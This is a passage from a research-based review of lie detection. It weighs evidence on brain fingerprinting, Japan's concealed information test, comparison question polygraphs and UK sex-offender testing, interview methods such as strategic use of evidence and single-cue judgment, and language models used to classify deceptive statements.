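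Farwell later developed and sold the method as "brain fingerprinting". He analyzes a longer stretch of the brain's response, which he calls the P300-MERMER and has patented. His software compares the shape of the waves instead of just the size of the P300. It reports that the information is present if the response to the probes resembles the response to known targets more than the response to irrelevant items in at least 90% of bootstrapping rounds. It reports that the information is absent if this happens in 30% or less, and anything in between is indeterminate.

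In 2012 Farwell reviewed 13 of his own studies and reported 100% accuracy. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), including Farwell's former co-author Donchin, called the review misleading in *A comment on Farwell (2012)* and said he should retract it. They found that the peer-reviewed evidence covered only 30 people and that Farwell had listed some participants twice. They also objected to his description of the P300 as a sign of recognition, because any event that violates a person's expectations can produce one. A large P300 therefore does not prove that the person remembers a crime.

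Farwell replied in *Brain fingerprinting* (Farwell and Richardson, 2013), written with Drew Richardson, a former FBI scientist. They said that the double counting was a matter of terminology, because the tables counted tests, not people. They also said that security restrictions at the FBI, the CIA and the US Navy had held back some of the research, and that they had now published another 76 tests without an error. Farwell had offered $100,000 to anyone who could beat the method. They argued that other laboratories got worse results because they had not followed Farwell's 20 standards, and that tests meeting those standards have an error rate below 1%.

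The data were too limited to support that claim. Tests of 30 people in the earlier peer-reviewed studies gave 48 correct verdicts and no errors, but a method with a true error rate of 6% would have about a 5% chance of doing that well. Even with the 76 new tests, the true rate could be above 2%. Farwell would need about 300 independent tests without an error to make a strong case for a rate below 1%.

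Farwell and Richardson also criticized Rosenfeld's method because its statistical confidence for innocent people averages 50%. But a comparison of P300 sizes should produce that average when the probe means nothing to the person, since probes and irrelevant items are then equally likely to evoke the larger P300.

A team in New Zealand settled part of the dispute by following Farwell's 20 standards, after leasing his equipment and training in its use. In *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (2022), Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues tested students on events from their own or another student's life. The system correctly classified all 9 students who knew the event and 18 of the 19 who did not, with one false positive. The team excluded three more students.

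The team got worse results when it tested 17 men on parole about their own or another parolee's crime. The system classified eight correctly, wrongly flagged one, and gave indeterminate results for three. Three men could not complete the test, and the team excluded two others. Farwell had claimed an error rate below 5% in every individual study that followed his standards, but one error in 12 completed tests is more than 8%. Afzali and colleagues saw considerable potential in the method but concluded that it was not yet as robust and accurate as earlier articles had described.

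Two years before the paper appeared, the University of Canterbury's *Brainwave activity that reveals knowledge of crime* (2020) was more optimistic. It announced that the project had confirmed the team's expectations of accuracy and that the team hoped to test real suspects with the police. The results of another experiment were more in line with this optimism. In *Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting* (2023), Afzali, Jones and colleagues correctly classified 15 of 16 people tested on their own experiences and 14 of 15 tested on someone else's. Some of the volunteers later tried and failed to beat the test by suppressing their memories, although other researchers have found that some countermeasures work against P300 tests.

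### Routine police work in Japan

Japan is the only country where police widely use the concealed information test, according to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019). About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year, and they no longer use the comparison question test. They record sweating, breathing, heart rate and pulse, which are easier than brain waves to measure outside a laboratory.

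The suspect must consent to the test. The examiner first asks what the suspect already knows about the crime and drops any question the suspect can answer. The suspect then secretly picks a playing card, and the examiner runs a practice test to see how the suspect's body reacts to a recognized item. For each real question, the examiner presents four to six options, 20 to 30 seconds apart, and repeats the set three to five times in different orders. A typical session covers four to seven questions.

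Japanese examiners judge the charts mainly by eye. In one experiment, 36 of them read the charts of 152 people without knowing who had committed a mock crime. They left a fifth of the cases undecided. In the rest, they detected 86.4% of the guilty and cleared 94.5% of the innocent.

A single question is much less reliable. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes an analysis of 113 questions from real cases in which later investigation confirmed that the suspects knew the answers. Skin conductance alone revealed recognition for 52.5% of the questions, and heart rate alone for 49.5%. Combining the measures should help. The analysis did not include innocent people, so it gives no false-positive rate.

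These figures matter because Japanese examiners report on each question separately and leave investigators to decide whether the suspect is guilty. A suspect who recognizes the time and place of a burglary, but not where the stolen object was kept, may have been the driver. This approach gives up the statistical protection of combining several questions. An innocent person has a 1 in 7,776 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct option on all five questions, but about a 60% chance of doing so on at least one. Examiners guard against chance reactions by repeating each question and looking for a consistent response.

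They also use the test to learn things the police don't know. In a missing-person case, they may name several cities and look for a reaction to one of them. In an experiment by Meixner and Rosenfeld, a P300 test of this kind detected 10 of 12 people who had planned a mock terrorist attack and flagged nobody else, but it identified only 21 of the 36 details correctly. A strong reaction might therefore be a reason to search one city first, but not to ignore the others. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues replaced the list with a dot moving across a map. Among their 81 participants, only those who knew the location of a planned attack showed changes in breathing and skin conductance as the dot passed over it.

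Outside Japan, interest has centered on brain waves. According to the National Academies guide, India has used P300 tests since 2003 and Singapore's police bought the technology in 2013. The guide also cites a report that police in Florida signed a contract in 2014. A purchase shows that the police were interested but doesn't show that the test works.

### Why American police rarely use it

Vrij calls this the best polygraph test available, and *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a 2026 article, describes it as the most scientifically validated test for concealed knowledge. Yet American examiners overwhelmingly prefer the comparison question test.

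One reason is that many cases don't offer enough secret details. Ben-Shakhar cites an estimate that examiners could have used the concealed information test in only 13.1% of the FBI's polygraph cases, assuming the test needs at least four questions. Comparison questions are easier to write, and they work for almost any accusation, even when the suspect admits being present but disputes what happened.

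Ben-Shakhar doubts that this explains the difference, since Japanese police have used the test for decades. His argument is only partly convincing, because five thousand tests a year show that many cases are suitable, but not what share of all cases they make up. Still, the number of secret details available depends partly on how the police work. Japanese examiners urge investigators to test suspects early, before the facts spread, and they will run a test with fewer known details than was assumed in the FBI estimate.

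The National Academies guide gives another explanation for why P300 tests are rare in the United States: suspects seldom volunteer, and the police cannot force them. But suspects' reluctance can't explain why examiners choose one kind of test over the other, because American suspects can also refuse an ordinary polygraph, and the Japanese test requires consent too.

Habit and confessions probably better explain why American examiners prefer the comparison question test to the concealed information test. Only 5 of the 20 certified American polygraph schools that Ben-Shakhar mentions formally taught the concealed information test. American examiners also often use the comparison question test to obtain confessions, which strengthen their belief that it works. In Japan, examiners work in police forensic laboratories, not as investigators, and Ben-Shakhar finds no sign that they use polygraph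 tests to extract confessions.

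## The case for the polygraph

If O.J. Simpson had said that he found his former wife dead but did not kill her, he would have had no hidden knowledge of the scene for a recognition test to reveal. Vrij points out in the 2025 debate hosted by CREST that an examiner using the comparison question test could still have asked him whether he killed her.

The test's best-known academic defender is Charles Honts, a psychologist at Boise State University who has studied it since 1980. The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, has also reviewed the evidence. Vrij's opponent in the debate was Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist at Newcastle University who led the trials that brought polygraph testing to British sex offenders. Grubin (2016), in *Polygraph Testing Of Sex Offenders*, argues that the test doesn't need a bodily reaction unique to lying. In his view,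 it is worthwhile if reactions during a well-run examination differ enough between liars and truth-tellers, and if people act on the results with the error rate in mind.

### How an examiner runs the test

The examination starts with an interview that can last two hours or more. The examiner tries to build rapport, goes over the questions, and assures the person that anyone who tells the truth will pass.

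The hardest part is preparing the comparison questions. In a murder case, the examiner might ask, "Have you ever hurt someone?" Most people have, but the examiner wants the suspect to say no. Vrij explains that examiners get a no by leading suspects to believe that a "yes" would make them look like the murderer. An innocent suspect then has a lie, or at least a doubtful answer, to worry about.

This is the probable-lie version of the test. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to answer falsely, for example by denying ever committing a traffic violation. The British Psychological Society has objected to polygraph testing because examiners mislead people about the importance of the comparison questions. Directed lies avoid much of this problem and seem to work about as well. Honts and Reavy, in *The Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, compared the two versions in a mock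 crime with 250 paid participants, and direct comparisons like theirs have generally found no significant difference in accuracy.

According to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), examiners usually ask three questions about the crime and three comparison questions. They typically ask the whole series three times while the instrument records the person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure.

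Examiners used to judge the whole chart by eye, but in the 1960s they began to score it. In the common seven-position system, the examiner compares the reaction to each question about the crime with the reaction to a comparison question and scores the difference from −3 to +3. A positive score means the comparison question produced the stronger reaction, as it should in a truthful person. The examiner adds up the scores and counts a high total as truthful, a low one as deceptive, and one near zero as inconclusive.

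*Reference Distributions for CQTs* (2015) gives typical total scores for a version of the test with two questions about the crime. Guilty people averaged −7 and innocent people +5, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. If the scores follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about 12% of each group.

A newer method, the Empirical Scoring System, uses a large set of confirmed cases to estimate how likely a verdict is to be wrong. Grubin considered this an improvement, though in 2016 he thought the system still needed independent validation.

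### Why the innocent should react differently

The traditional explanation for a suspect's reactions to polygraph questions is that he fears being caught in a lie, either about the crime if he is guilty or about his past if he is innocent. The National Research Council describes another theory, that the body reacts strongly when the habit of answering truthfully conflicts with a reason to lie. But people also react to questions they don't have to answer aloud, and an innocent suspect who expects the examiner to disbelieve him is in conflict too.

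Grubin rejects fear as the main explanation because people react even when they have nothing to lose, such as when an experimenter tells them to pick a number and then deny having picked it. He thinks people react most to the question that matters most to them and takes the most mental work to answer. On this view, the answer to the comparison question doesn't have to be a lie. Grubin mentions a study in which the comparison question was whether there is something odd about the color blue. The examiner only had to make the person think the question was important.

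This theory fits the laboratory results better than an explanation based on fear, but it is still open to Ben-Shakhar's objection that the accusation alarms innocent suspects too. Vrij also accuses Grubin of borrowing the theory behind the concealed information test. That theory doesn't apply easily to the comparison question test, because even an innocent person can tell which question is the accusation.

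Vrij says Honts is more candid, in that he admits nobody knows why the test works but thinks this doesn't matter. That may misrepresent Honts's position. In their 2021 article, Honts and colleagues list the supposed lack of a theory among several criticisms they say have no merit.

The interview also lets the examiner's opinion affect the result. An examiner who believes a suspect is guilty may stress the murder question more, which makes the suspect more likely to fail, while one who believes the suspect is innocent may stress the comparison question instead. In the CREST debate, Grubin said that Simpson, whom a jury acquitted of the murder, had failed two comparison question tests, one of them among the worst failures the examiner had ever seen. Vrij was not surprised, since most people assumed at the time that Simpson was guilty.

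Grubin agrees that such bias exists but regards it as bad practice, and his own program tries to prevent it through training, supervision and quality control. A common safeguard is to have a second examiner score the charts without knowing the first one's verdict. This can correct biased scoring but not any effect the interview had on the suspect's reactions, so someone has to review the interview as well.

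### What the accuracy figures mean

The National Research Council found 52 usable sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index, or AUC, was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.81 to 0.91. Seven sets of field results, covering 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89, too close to the laboratory figure to count as a real difference. In studies where the polygraph wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, it caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars.

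Grubin's 2016 article presents the range from 0.81 to 0.91 as an accuracy of 81% to 91%. In the debate, both he and Vrij said the Council had reported 80% to 90%. The Council had warned that its index does not translate into a percentage of correct verdicts. If the scores follow bell curves and the cutoff is balanced, an index of 0.81 means about 73% of verdicts are correct, and 0.91 means about 83%. Examiners can be more accurate on the charts they choose to judge, but only by leaving others undecided. The Council also thought its range probably overstated accuracy in real investigations.

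The American Polygraph Association published its own review in 2011. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, combined 38 studies. Among tests about a single incident, 11% were inconclusive and 89% of the rest produced a correct verdict, or about 79% of all single-incident tests.

Gougler and colleagues, a committee from the polygraph profession, left two techniques out of their averages even though both appeared to be right more than 99% of the time. The people who developed these techniques had also run the studies and taken part in them. In research on one technique, the committee at first received only the scores that had led to correct verdicts. In research on the other, the investigators had dropped a truthful participant who made a false confession. The committee also concluded that every technique it reviewed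 detected liars better than chance, but that the evidence did not show this for clearing truthful people.

Honts and colleagues searched more broadly, collecting 138 sets of results with 11,053 verdicts. They measured accuracy with a correlation that gives partial credit for inconclusive results. It averaged 0.69, where 0 would mean no relationship between the verdicts and the facts and 1 a perfect one. To illustrate this level of accuracy, they pooled the 11 studies closest to the median. Leaving out inconclusive results, 86% of the verdicts were correct, but the test was better at catching the guilty (91.6%) than at clearing the innocent (78.9%). Because 18.3% of innocent people got an inconclusive result, only about 64% of all innocent people passed.

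Honts and colleagues argue that investigators should compare the polygraph with what they would otherwise rely on, which is often their own impression. People who judge honesty without special methods are right about 54% of the time. If 66% of the people charged with a crime are guilty, passing the test would raise the probability that a suspect is innocent from 34% to about 81%, based on the median studies. An ordinary person's judgment that the suspect is truthful would raise it by only 5 percentage points. This is a good argument for using the polygraph instead of guesswork, but a weaker one for using it instead of a well-planned interview. Vrij points out that the 54% figure comes from untrained people judging single statements, and that some interview methods reach 75% accuracy or more.

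William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and Ben-Shakhar reject the claim that newer research has vindicated the test. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), they conclude that the quality of the research has changed little since the Council's report and that the test's true error rate is still unknown. Honts and colleagues reply that 59 of their 138 sets of results appeared after the Council stopped collecting data. They also found that accuracy was higher when more was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61 in experiments that offered no reward or punishment, 0.65 in those that did, and 0.76 in real cases. If experiments overstated the test's accuracy, as the critics claim, one would expect accuracy to be lower in real cases.

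But the high figure for real cases may come from how researchers choose them. They rely almost entirely on cases that ended in a confession, which can hide the test's mistakes. Honts and colleagues themselves call it disturbing that the methods are so alike. The newer reviews therefore add evidence that the test does better than chance, but they don't settle how often it is wrong in police work. They are also not fully independent of each other or of the industry, because Mark Handler worked on both and by 2021 was employed by Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

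### Disclosures and the British program

Supporters also value the polygraph for what people admit when they take it. Grubin became interested in the polygraph in the late 1990s, when an American probation officer told him she valued the information it produced enough that she would quit if her program stopped using it.

In a small British pilot that began in 2001, 78% of the sex offenders who took a first test failed it, and they disclosed an average of 2.45 risky behaviors. A larger trial followed in 2003. According to Newcastle University's *Introduction of a policy of mandatory polygraph assessment of high-risk sex offenders*, 347 offenders in ten areas (43% of those eligible) volunteered. About 70% of first tests led to a new disclosure relevant to their supervision.

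Grubin describes the result as a roughly five-fold increase over areas without testing. His published article reported that the odds of a disclosure were 14 times as high. The two figures are compatible. If 70% of tested offenders and 14% of untested offenders disclosed something, the share is five times as high and the odds about 14 times as high.

*An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) describes serious weaknesses in the trial. The tested offenders were volunteers, and the comparison group did not match them well. Disclosure forms were missing for about half of the tested offenders. The officers supervising the comparison group had to report on conversations from months earlier.

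In 2007 Parliament allowed a trial of compulsory polygraph testing, which began in 2009 in the East and West Midlands. Gannon and colleagues at the University of Kent evaluated it independently. They telephoned supervising officers every three months and compared 332 tested offenders with 303 in areas without testing.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one relevant disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
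| Average disclosures per offender | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average disclosures in ordinary supervision | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Recalled to prison | 70 | 42 |

With compulsory testing and better data, the five-fold increase shrank. About one and a half times as many people made a disclosure in the tested group as in the comparison group, and the tested group made about twice as many disclosures, though these were no more serious. The tested offenders also disclosed no more in ordinary meetings with their supervising officers, so testing does not seem to have made them more open in general.

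The extra disclosures came from the polygraph sessions, and nearly two-thirds of those disclosures came in the interview before the test began. Gannon and colleagues infer that people talk because they know a test is about to happen. Vrij's simpler explanation is that any extra interview will produce new disclosures. We can't tell from the trial who is right, because nobody gave the comparison group an extra interview. Gannon and colleagues acknowledge this gap but believe that the polygraph would still have led to more disclosures. Grubin adds that offenders in his program have often had good interviews already, and still reveal more when they take the test.

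Even if the polygraph makes people talk, it may not need to be accurate to have that effect. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. Grubin replies that the belief isn't false if the polygraph is accurate enough to justify it. He may be right, but the disclosures themselves can't prove that accuracy.

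An examiner who wants admissions can also do harm. According to testimony in a 2016 criminal case, described by Honts and colleagues, the FBI's polygraph program put great weight on not missing liars and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts estimated that 83% of innocent people tested under that policy would be interrogated and might falsely confess.

Vrij's main objection to the British program is that disclosures are only a means to an end, and that testing has no effect on reoffending. Grubin says there is no evidence either way. Gannon and colleagues describe one study in which McGrath and colleagues followed American sex offenders for five years. Those who took polygraph tests committed new sexual offenses at about the same rate as those who did not, but fewer of them committed violent offenses (2.9% against 11.5%). However, the tested group took a test only about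 once every 22 months, so the study is weak evidence about a program that tests people every few months. Vrij is right that nobody has shown a reduction in sexual offending, but the evidence is too limited to rule one out.

Based on the compulsory trial, ministers decided to introduce testing nationally, and in 2014 it became mandatory for high-risk sex offenders on parole in England and Wales. The authorities have since extended it to domestic abusers and to terrorist offenders whom they consider high risk. In the trial, officers could send someone back to prison for what the person disclosed, but not for failing a test. Vrij argues that this gives people who fail a reason to admit something minor and keep quiet about the rest.

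*Revealing info on polygraphs* (Rhodes, 2020) reports that a two-year project led by Jane Wood at the University of Kent also found more disclosures when police used the tests, both among people suspected of sexual offenses and among those convicted.

### Which tests have the best support

Most of the British tests don't concern a known crime. The examiner may instead ask whether an offender has entered a forbidden area or been alone with a child in recent months. Grubin concedes that such tests are less accurate than those about a single incident, for two reasons. First, the examiner asks about three matters three times each instead of one matter nine times, which gives less data on each. Second, each added matter is another chance to flag an honest person. If that chance is 10% per matter and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag across three matters is 27%.

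Vrij's more basic objection is that someone can truthfully deny everything on the examiner's list and still have done something else, and people who take the test repeatedly learn what is on the list. A pass may then give supervising officers false confidence. This matters in practice because officers in the compulsory trial most often said the results were useful for giving them confidence that an offender was keeping to the rules.

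Grubin nevertheless puts the accuracy of these tests at around 80%, though he agreed in the debate that the research to prove it is lacking. Vrij replied that a figure unsupported by peer-reviewed studies is not evidence. Grubin has cited two anonymous surveys in which American sex offenders described their own tests, and their answers implied an accuracy of 80% to 90%. But in one of the surveys, the offenders said they had been lying in only 32 of the 66 tests they failed. Offenders may well deny a lie that an examiner caught, so the surveys can't show whether the tests are accurate.

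The formats can be ranked roughly as follows:

| Format | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed information test | Median index of 0.88 in 13 sets of laboratory results | Needs details that only the culprit knows |
| Comparison questions about one incident | Median index of 0.85 in 37 sets of laboratory results; 86% to 89% of verdicts correct in later reviews | Innocent people may react to the accusation |
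| Comparison questions about several matters | 85% of verdicts correct in the review by Gougler and colleagues | Less data on each question and more false alarms |
| Repeated tests of offenders' recent behavior | More disclosures, but no good measure of accuracy | May miss whatever the examiner didn't ask about |
| Relevant-irrelevant test | Even Grubin considers it very poor | Compares an accusation with a neutral question, such as whether today is Friday |

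Vrij ranks the concealed information test first mainly because of its logic. The difference between 0.88 and 0.85 was not statistically significant, and Honts and colleagues object that nobody has established the test's accuracy in real cases. They also calculate that Japanese police use it in only about 0.6% of criminal investigations.

In their debate, *Useful Tool or Means to Fool?*, Grubin and Vrij agree that the polygraph records the body's reactions well, and that its accuracy depends on the questions and how the examiner asks them. Both accept that testing sex offenders leads to more disclosures. Vrij doesn't object to the practice, as long as officers treat the polygraph as one tool among several and don't assume that it is 80% accurate. Both also want laboratory experiments on tests that cover several matters, alongside better field studies. Vrij suggests reversing the usual order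 in some of these studies by putting the polygraph before the interview, to find out which of the two gets people to talk.

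## The case for judging what people say and how they behave

Vrij prefers a well-planned interview to the polygraph, and police will usually hold an interview anyway. But in an interview, a listener must judge whether the person is lying, and listeners have a poor record of detecting lies.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 speakers, with one statement of just under a minute from each speaker. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time.

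People judging whether statements were true correctly accepted 61% of the truths but caught only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their AUC was about 0.57, and a verdict of "liar" multiplied the odds of a lie by only about 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 12%.

Professional experience hardly improves lie detection. In 19 of the studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as other people and were no more accurate. Across all the studies, professionals were more suspicious but still right less than 55% of the time. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across the groups tested, but Bond and DePaulo attribute such extremes mostly to chance in small experiments.

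Seeing the speaker doesn't help much either. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and in direct comparisons they did better with a written transcript. Speakers who had a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying, though they sounded no less honest. Yet American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor.

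### Why liars are hard to spot

People around the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, communication researcher Levine (2018) noted in an article criticizing the sale of lessons on nonverbal cues. The research doesn't support that belief. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Malone and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible signs of lying differ between liars and truth-tellers. Liars were more tense and less forthcoming. Their stories were less convincing and had fewer unusual details and ordinary imperfections. But many behaviors had little or no connection with lying.

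The typical behavioral cue to deception is very weak. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median Cohen's *d* of 0.10 for 88 cues. Relying on one cue of that strength would give an AUC of about 0.53.

People might therefore fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because even the right signs are faint. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations and concluded that faint signs were the main problem. People may say that liars look away, but their judgments depend mostly on better cues. If that is right, teaching people what to look for can help only to a limited extent, and an interviewer would do better to increase the differences between how liars and truth-tellers behave.

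### Questions that separate liars from truth-tellers

Vrij, the Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig of John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York have built their methods on this idea. An honest person can draw on memory and usually doesn't mind if someone checks the story. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and avoid anything the interviewer could disprove. A good interviewer tries to bring these difficulties out.

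The oldest of the methods examines the account itself. Psychologists developed Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a form of statement analysis, to assess children's testimony about sexual abuse, and German courts use it. A trained analyst scores a transcript for features more common in memories than in inventions, such as rich detail, unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections. Suppose one woman says that a man grabbed her bag and ran. Another says that the strap broke and the man dropped the bag and came back for it, then corrects herself about which hand he used. The second account would score higher. In a related method, reality monitoring, the analyst looks for sights, sounds, places and times. Neither method would detect an honest mistake such as Jennifer Thompson's.

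Vrij also tries to make the interview more demanding. Like the supporters of brain scans, he assumes that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. If a suspect claims to have had dinner with a friend, the interviewer can ask him to describe the evening in reverse order, which should be harder for a liar because he is already making more effort. The interviewer can also encourage the suspect to say more, which is easier for someone remembering a real dinner. Or he can ask something the suspect is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as where the friend sat in relation to the door. If the two invented the dinner, the friend may give a different answer in a separate interview.

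Another method, the verifiability approach, counts details that someone could check. Liars want to include details because they make a story convincing, but any that can be checked could expose the lie. "I bought a coffee with my card at the station, and Anna from work was behind me" gives the police a payment and a witness to look for. "I walked around the park, it was windy, and a man was feeding the pigeons" is just as vivid but gives them almost nothing to check. The analyst counts the details police could check, whether or not they do. This makes it difficult to judge an honest person who spent the evening at home alone and may have few such details to offer.

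Granhag and Hartwig's strategic use of evidence relies on evidence the interviewer already has. Suppose someone has stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a man's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at the start, a thief can make up an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. So the interviewer first asks the man to describe his visit to the shop, then whether he saw or touched any bags, and only then reveals the fingerprints. An innocent man who moved the briefcase out of the way will probably say so. A thief is more likely to deny going near it, which contradicts the evidence.

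In 2006 Hartwig, Granhag and two colleagues tested this method with 82 Swedish police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the method reached the right verdict 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Each group conducted only 41 interviews, so the true figure for the trained group could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. Like the concealed information test, the method requires the police to have information without the suspect knowing that the police have it.

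Still, this approach resembles the way people uncover lies in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo describe research in which people explained how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. More often they had learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

### How much the interview methods help

People using interview strategies or statement analysis can tell lies from truths around 70% of the time, according to Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. The best-known estimate comes from Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), who pooled studies of the cognitive approach, which consists of three techniques, namely adding mental load, encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions. Fourteen of these studies compared the approach directly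 with a standard interview.

| Share judged correctly | Standard approach | Cognitive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 57% | 67% |
| Lies | 47% | 67% |
| All statements | 56% | 71% |

The figures in the bottom row are higher than the averages of the two rows above, so they presumably include experiments that reported only a total. The gain is about 15 percentage points whether we use the bottom row or those averages. A method that judged 71% of truths and 71% of lies correctly would have an AUC of about 0.78, well above the 0.57 for unaided judges but below the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.86.

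Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalyzed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that Vrij and his co-authors had combined experiments in which a person decided who was lying with experiments in which researchers coded the statements and sorted them with a statistical formula. Such a formula may do less well on new statements. Levine and his co-authors also objected that some of the data were unreliable and that some control groups had done abnormally badly, which made the cognitive approach look better by comparison.

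Many of the experiments were too small to measure accuracy well. Having 50 judges each watch 20 recordings produces 1,000 judgments, while having 50 interviewers each question one person produces only 50 verdicts. About 40% of the experiments with human judges in Vrij's analysis used the second design. With 50 verdicts, a method no better than unaided judgment could easily score anywhere from 40% to 68%.

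The critics' analysis means that 71% is probably too optimistic, especially for an ordinary officer who has to decide during the interview, but it doesn't show that the cognitive approach is useless. The higher figures for particular methods, including the 75% that Vrij cited in his debate with Grubin, need the same caution. Bond and DePaulo had already seen researchers announce accuracy of about 70% as a breakthrough when chance was the most likely explanation.

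### Relying on one good cue

Some training programs respond to weak cues by teaching more of them. One system has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn, and American airport security staff learned to watch for 92. Verschuere and colleagues instead chose one of the best-supported cues, the amount of detail, and told people to ignore everything else. They argued that a long list inevitably includes weak cues, that people struggle to combine cues that conflict, and that a formula built from many cues often does worse on new statements.

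In their early experiments, volunteers read true and false alibis. Some judged whether each alibi was deceptive, using any cue they liked, and could not tell the two apart. Others rated only how detailed the alibis were, without knowing that the experiment was about lying, and gave clearly higher ratings to the true ones. A third group rated how much of each alibi someone could check, with similar results.

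To turn these ratings into verdicts, Verschuere and colleagues chose a cutoff from one experiment and applied it to another. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly and ratings of checkable detail 69% to 70%, compared with 50% to 52% for unguided judgments. The second experiment had new judges but the same 64 alibis, so it doesn't show that the cutoff would work on other statements. The researchers also averaged several people's ratings of each alibi, which evens out individual errors in a way that a police officer working alone can't.

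The rule also worked well in live interviews. Four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts for detail on a scale from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. This is impressive for such a simple rule, but with only 44 interviews, the true accuracy could be as low as 65%. The study also had no comparison group of interviewers who didn't use the rule.

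Verschuere and colleagues then compared judging honesty by detail alone with judging it by four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people.

| | Detail alone | Four cues |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no explicit decision rule | 58.9% | 54.3% |
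| Repeat, no explicit decision rule | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Original, explicit decision rule for detail | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Repeat, explicit decision rule for detail | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The advantage of a single cue disappeared when judges had no explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict, and shrank from about seven percentage points to three when they had one. Zickfeld and Elbæk count the second result as a successful replication, but by their own calculation the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the advantage was real as if there was none. The people who used four cues also did much better than the usual 54%. The benefit may therefore come more from getting judges to concentrate on what the speaker says than from limiting them to one cue.

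A fixed cutoff is also hard to apply, because some honest people say little and some liars talk a lot. Investigators told Vrij's group that they couldn't count details during an interview and didn't know how many to expect from an honest person. The group has since proposed counting complications, such as a missed train or a wrong turning, which are more common in true accounts. It compares them with features more typical of lies, such as facts that anyone would know about a place and excuses for not remembering more.

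### Programs that read statements

Computer programs can apply such methods to thousands of statements. For years, researchers have trained classifiers to separate true from false texts by their words, and one early program reached 89.8% accuracy on deceptive opinions. Most of this research treats a statement as wholly true or wholly false, although liars often change only part of a true story.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, studied lies of this kind. They asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a job interview. Each person also wrote a version with some false information that would bring them an advantage, such as a larger insurance payment. Participants had a chance to win £50 if experts found the false version credible. Afterwards, they marked the untrue parts.

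The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, to classify the statements, and it was right 64% of the time. The typical deceptive statement was about two-thirds true, and people had taken many of the false parts from their own past. This is also a problem for human analysts, because a driver who describes a real collision and changes only the color of the traffic light can keep nearly all the detail and complications of a genuine memory.

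Other researchers have asked general-purpose language models to judge statements without training them for the task. David Markowitz of Michigan State University, working with Levine, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 experiments. In one experiment, Gemini correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, compared with 50% for a program that called everyone a liar.

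The same model showed the opposite bias when it judged statements about friends, accepting 71.7% of them as true. It judged 57.7% of these statements correctly, its best result. It did worst on a set of interviews that people had judged with more than 70% accuracy. When the share of liars was realistic, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, presumably because most of the speakers were honest and it still classified them as lying.

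Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve language models' judgments by giving them a theory of deception. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with seven theories. The models judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. In half of the 39,200 judgments, the model also received relevant passages from research on the theory.

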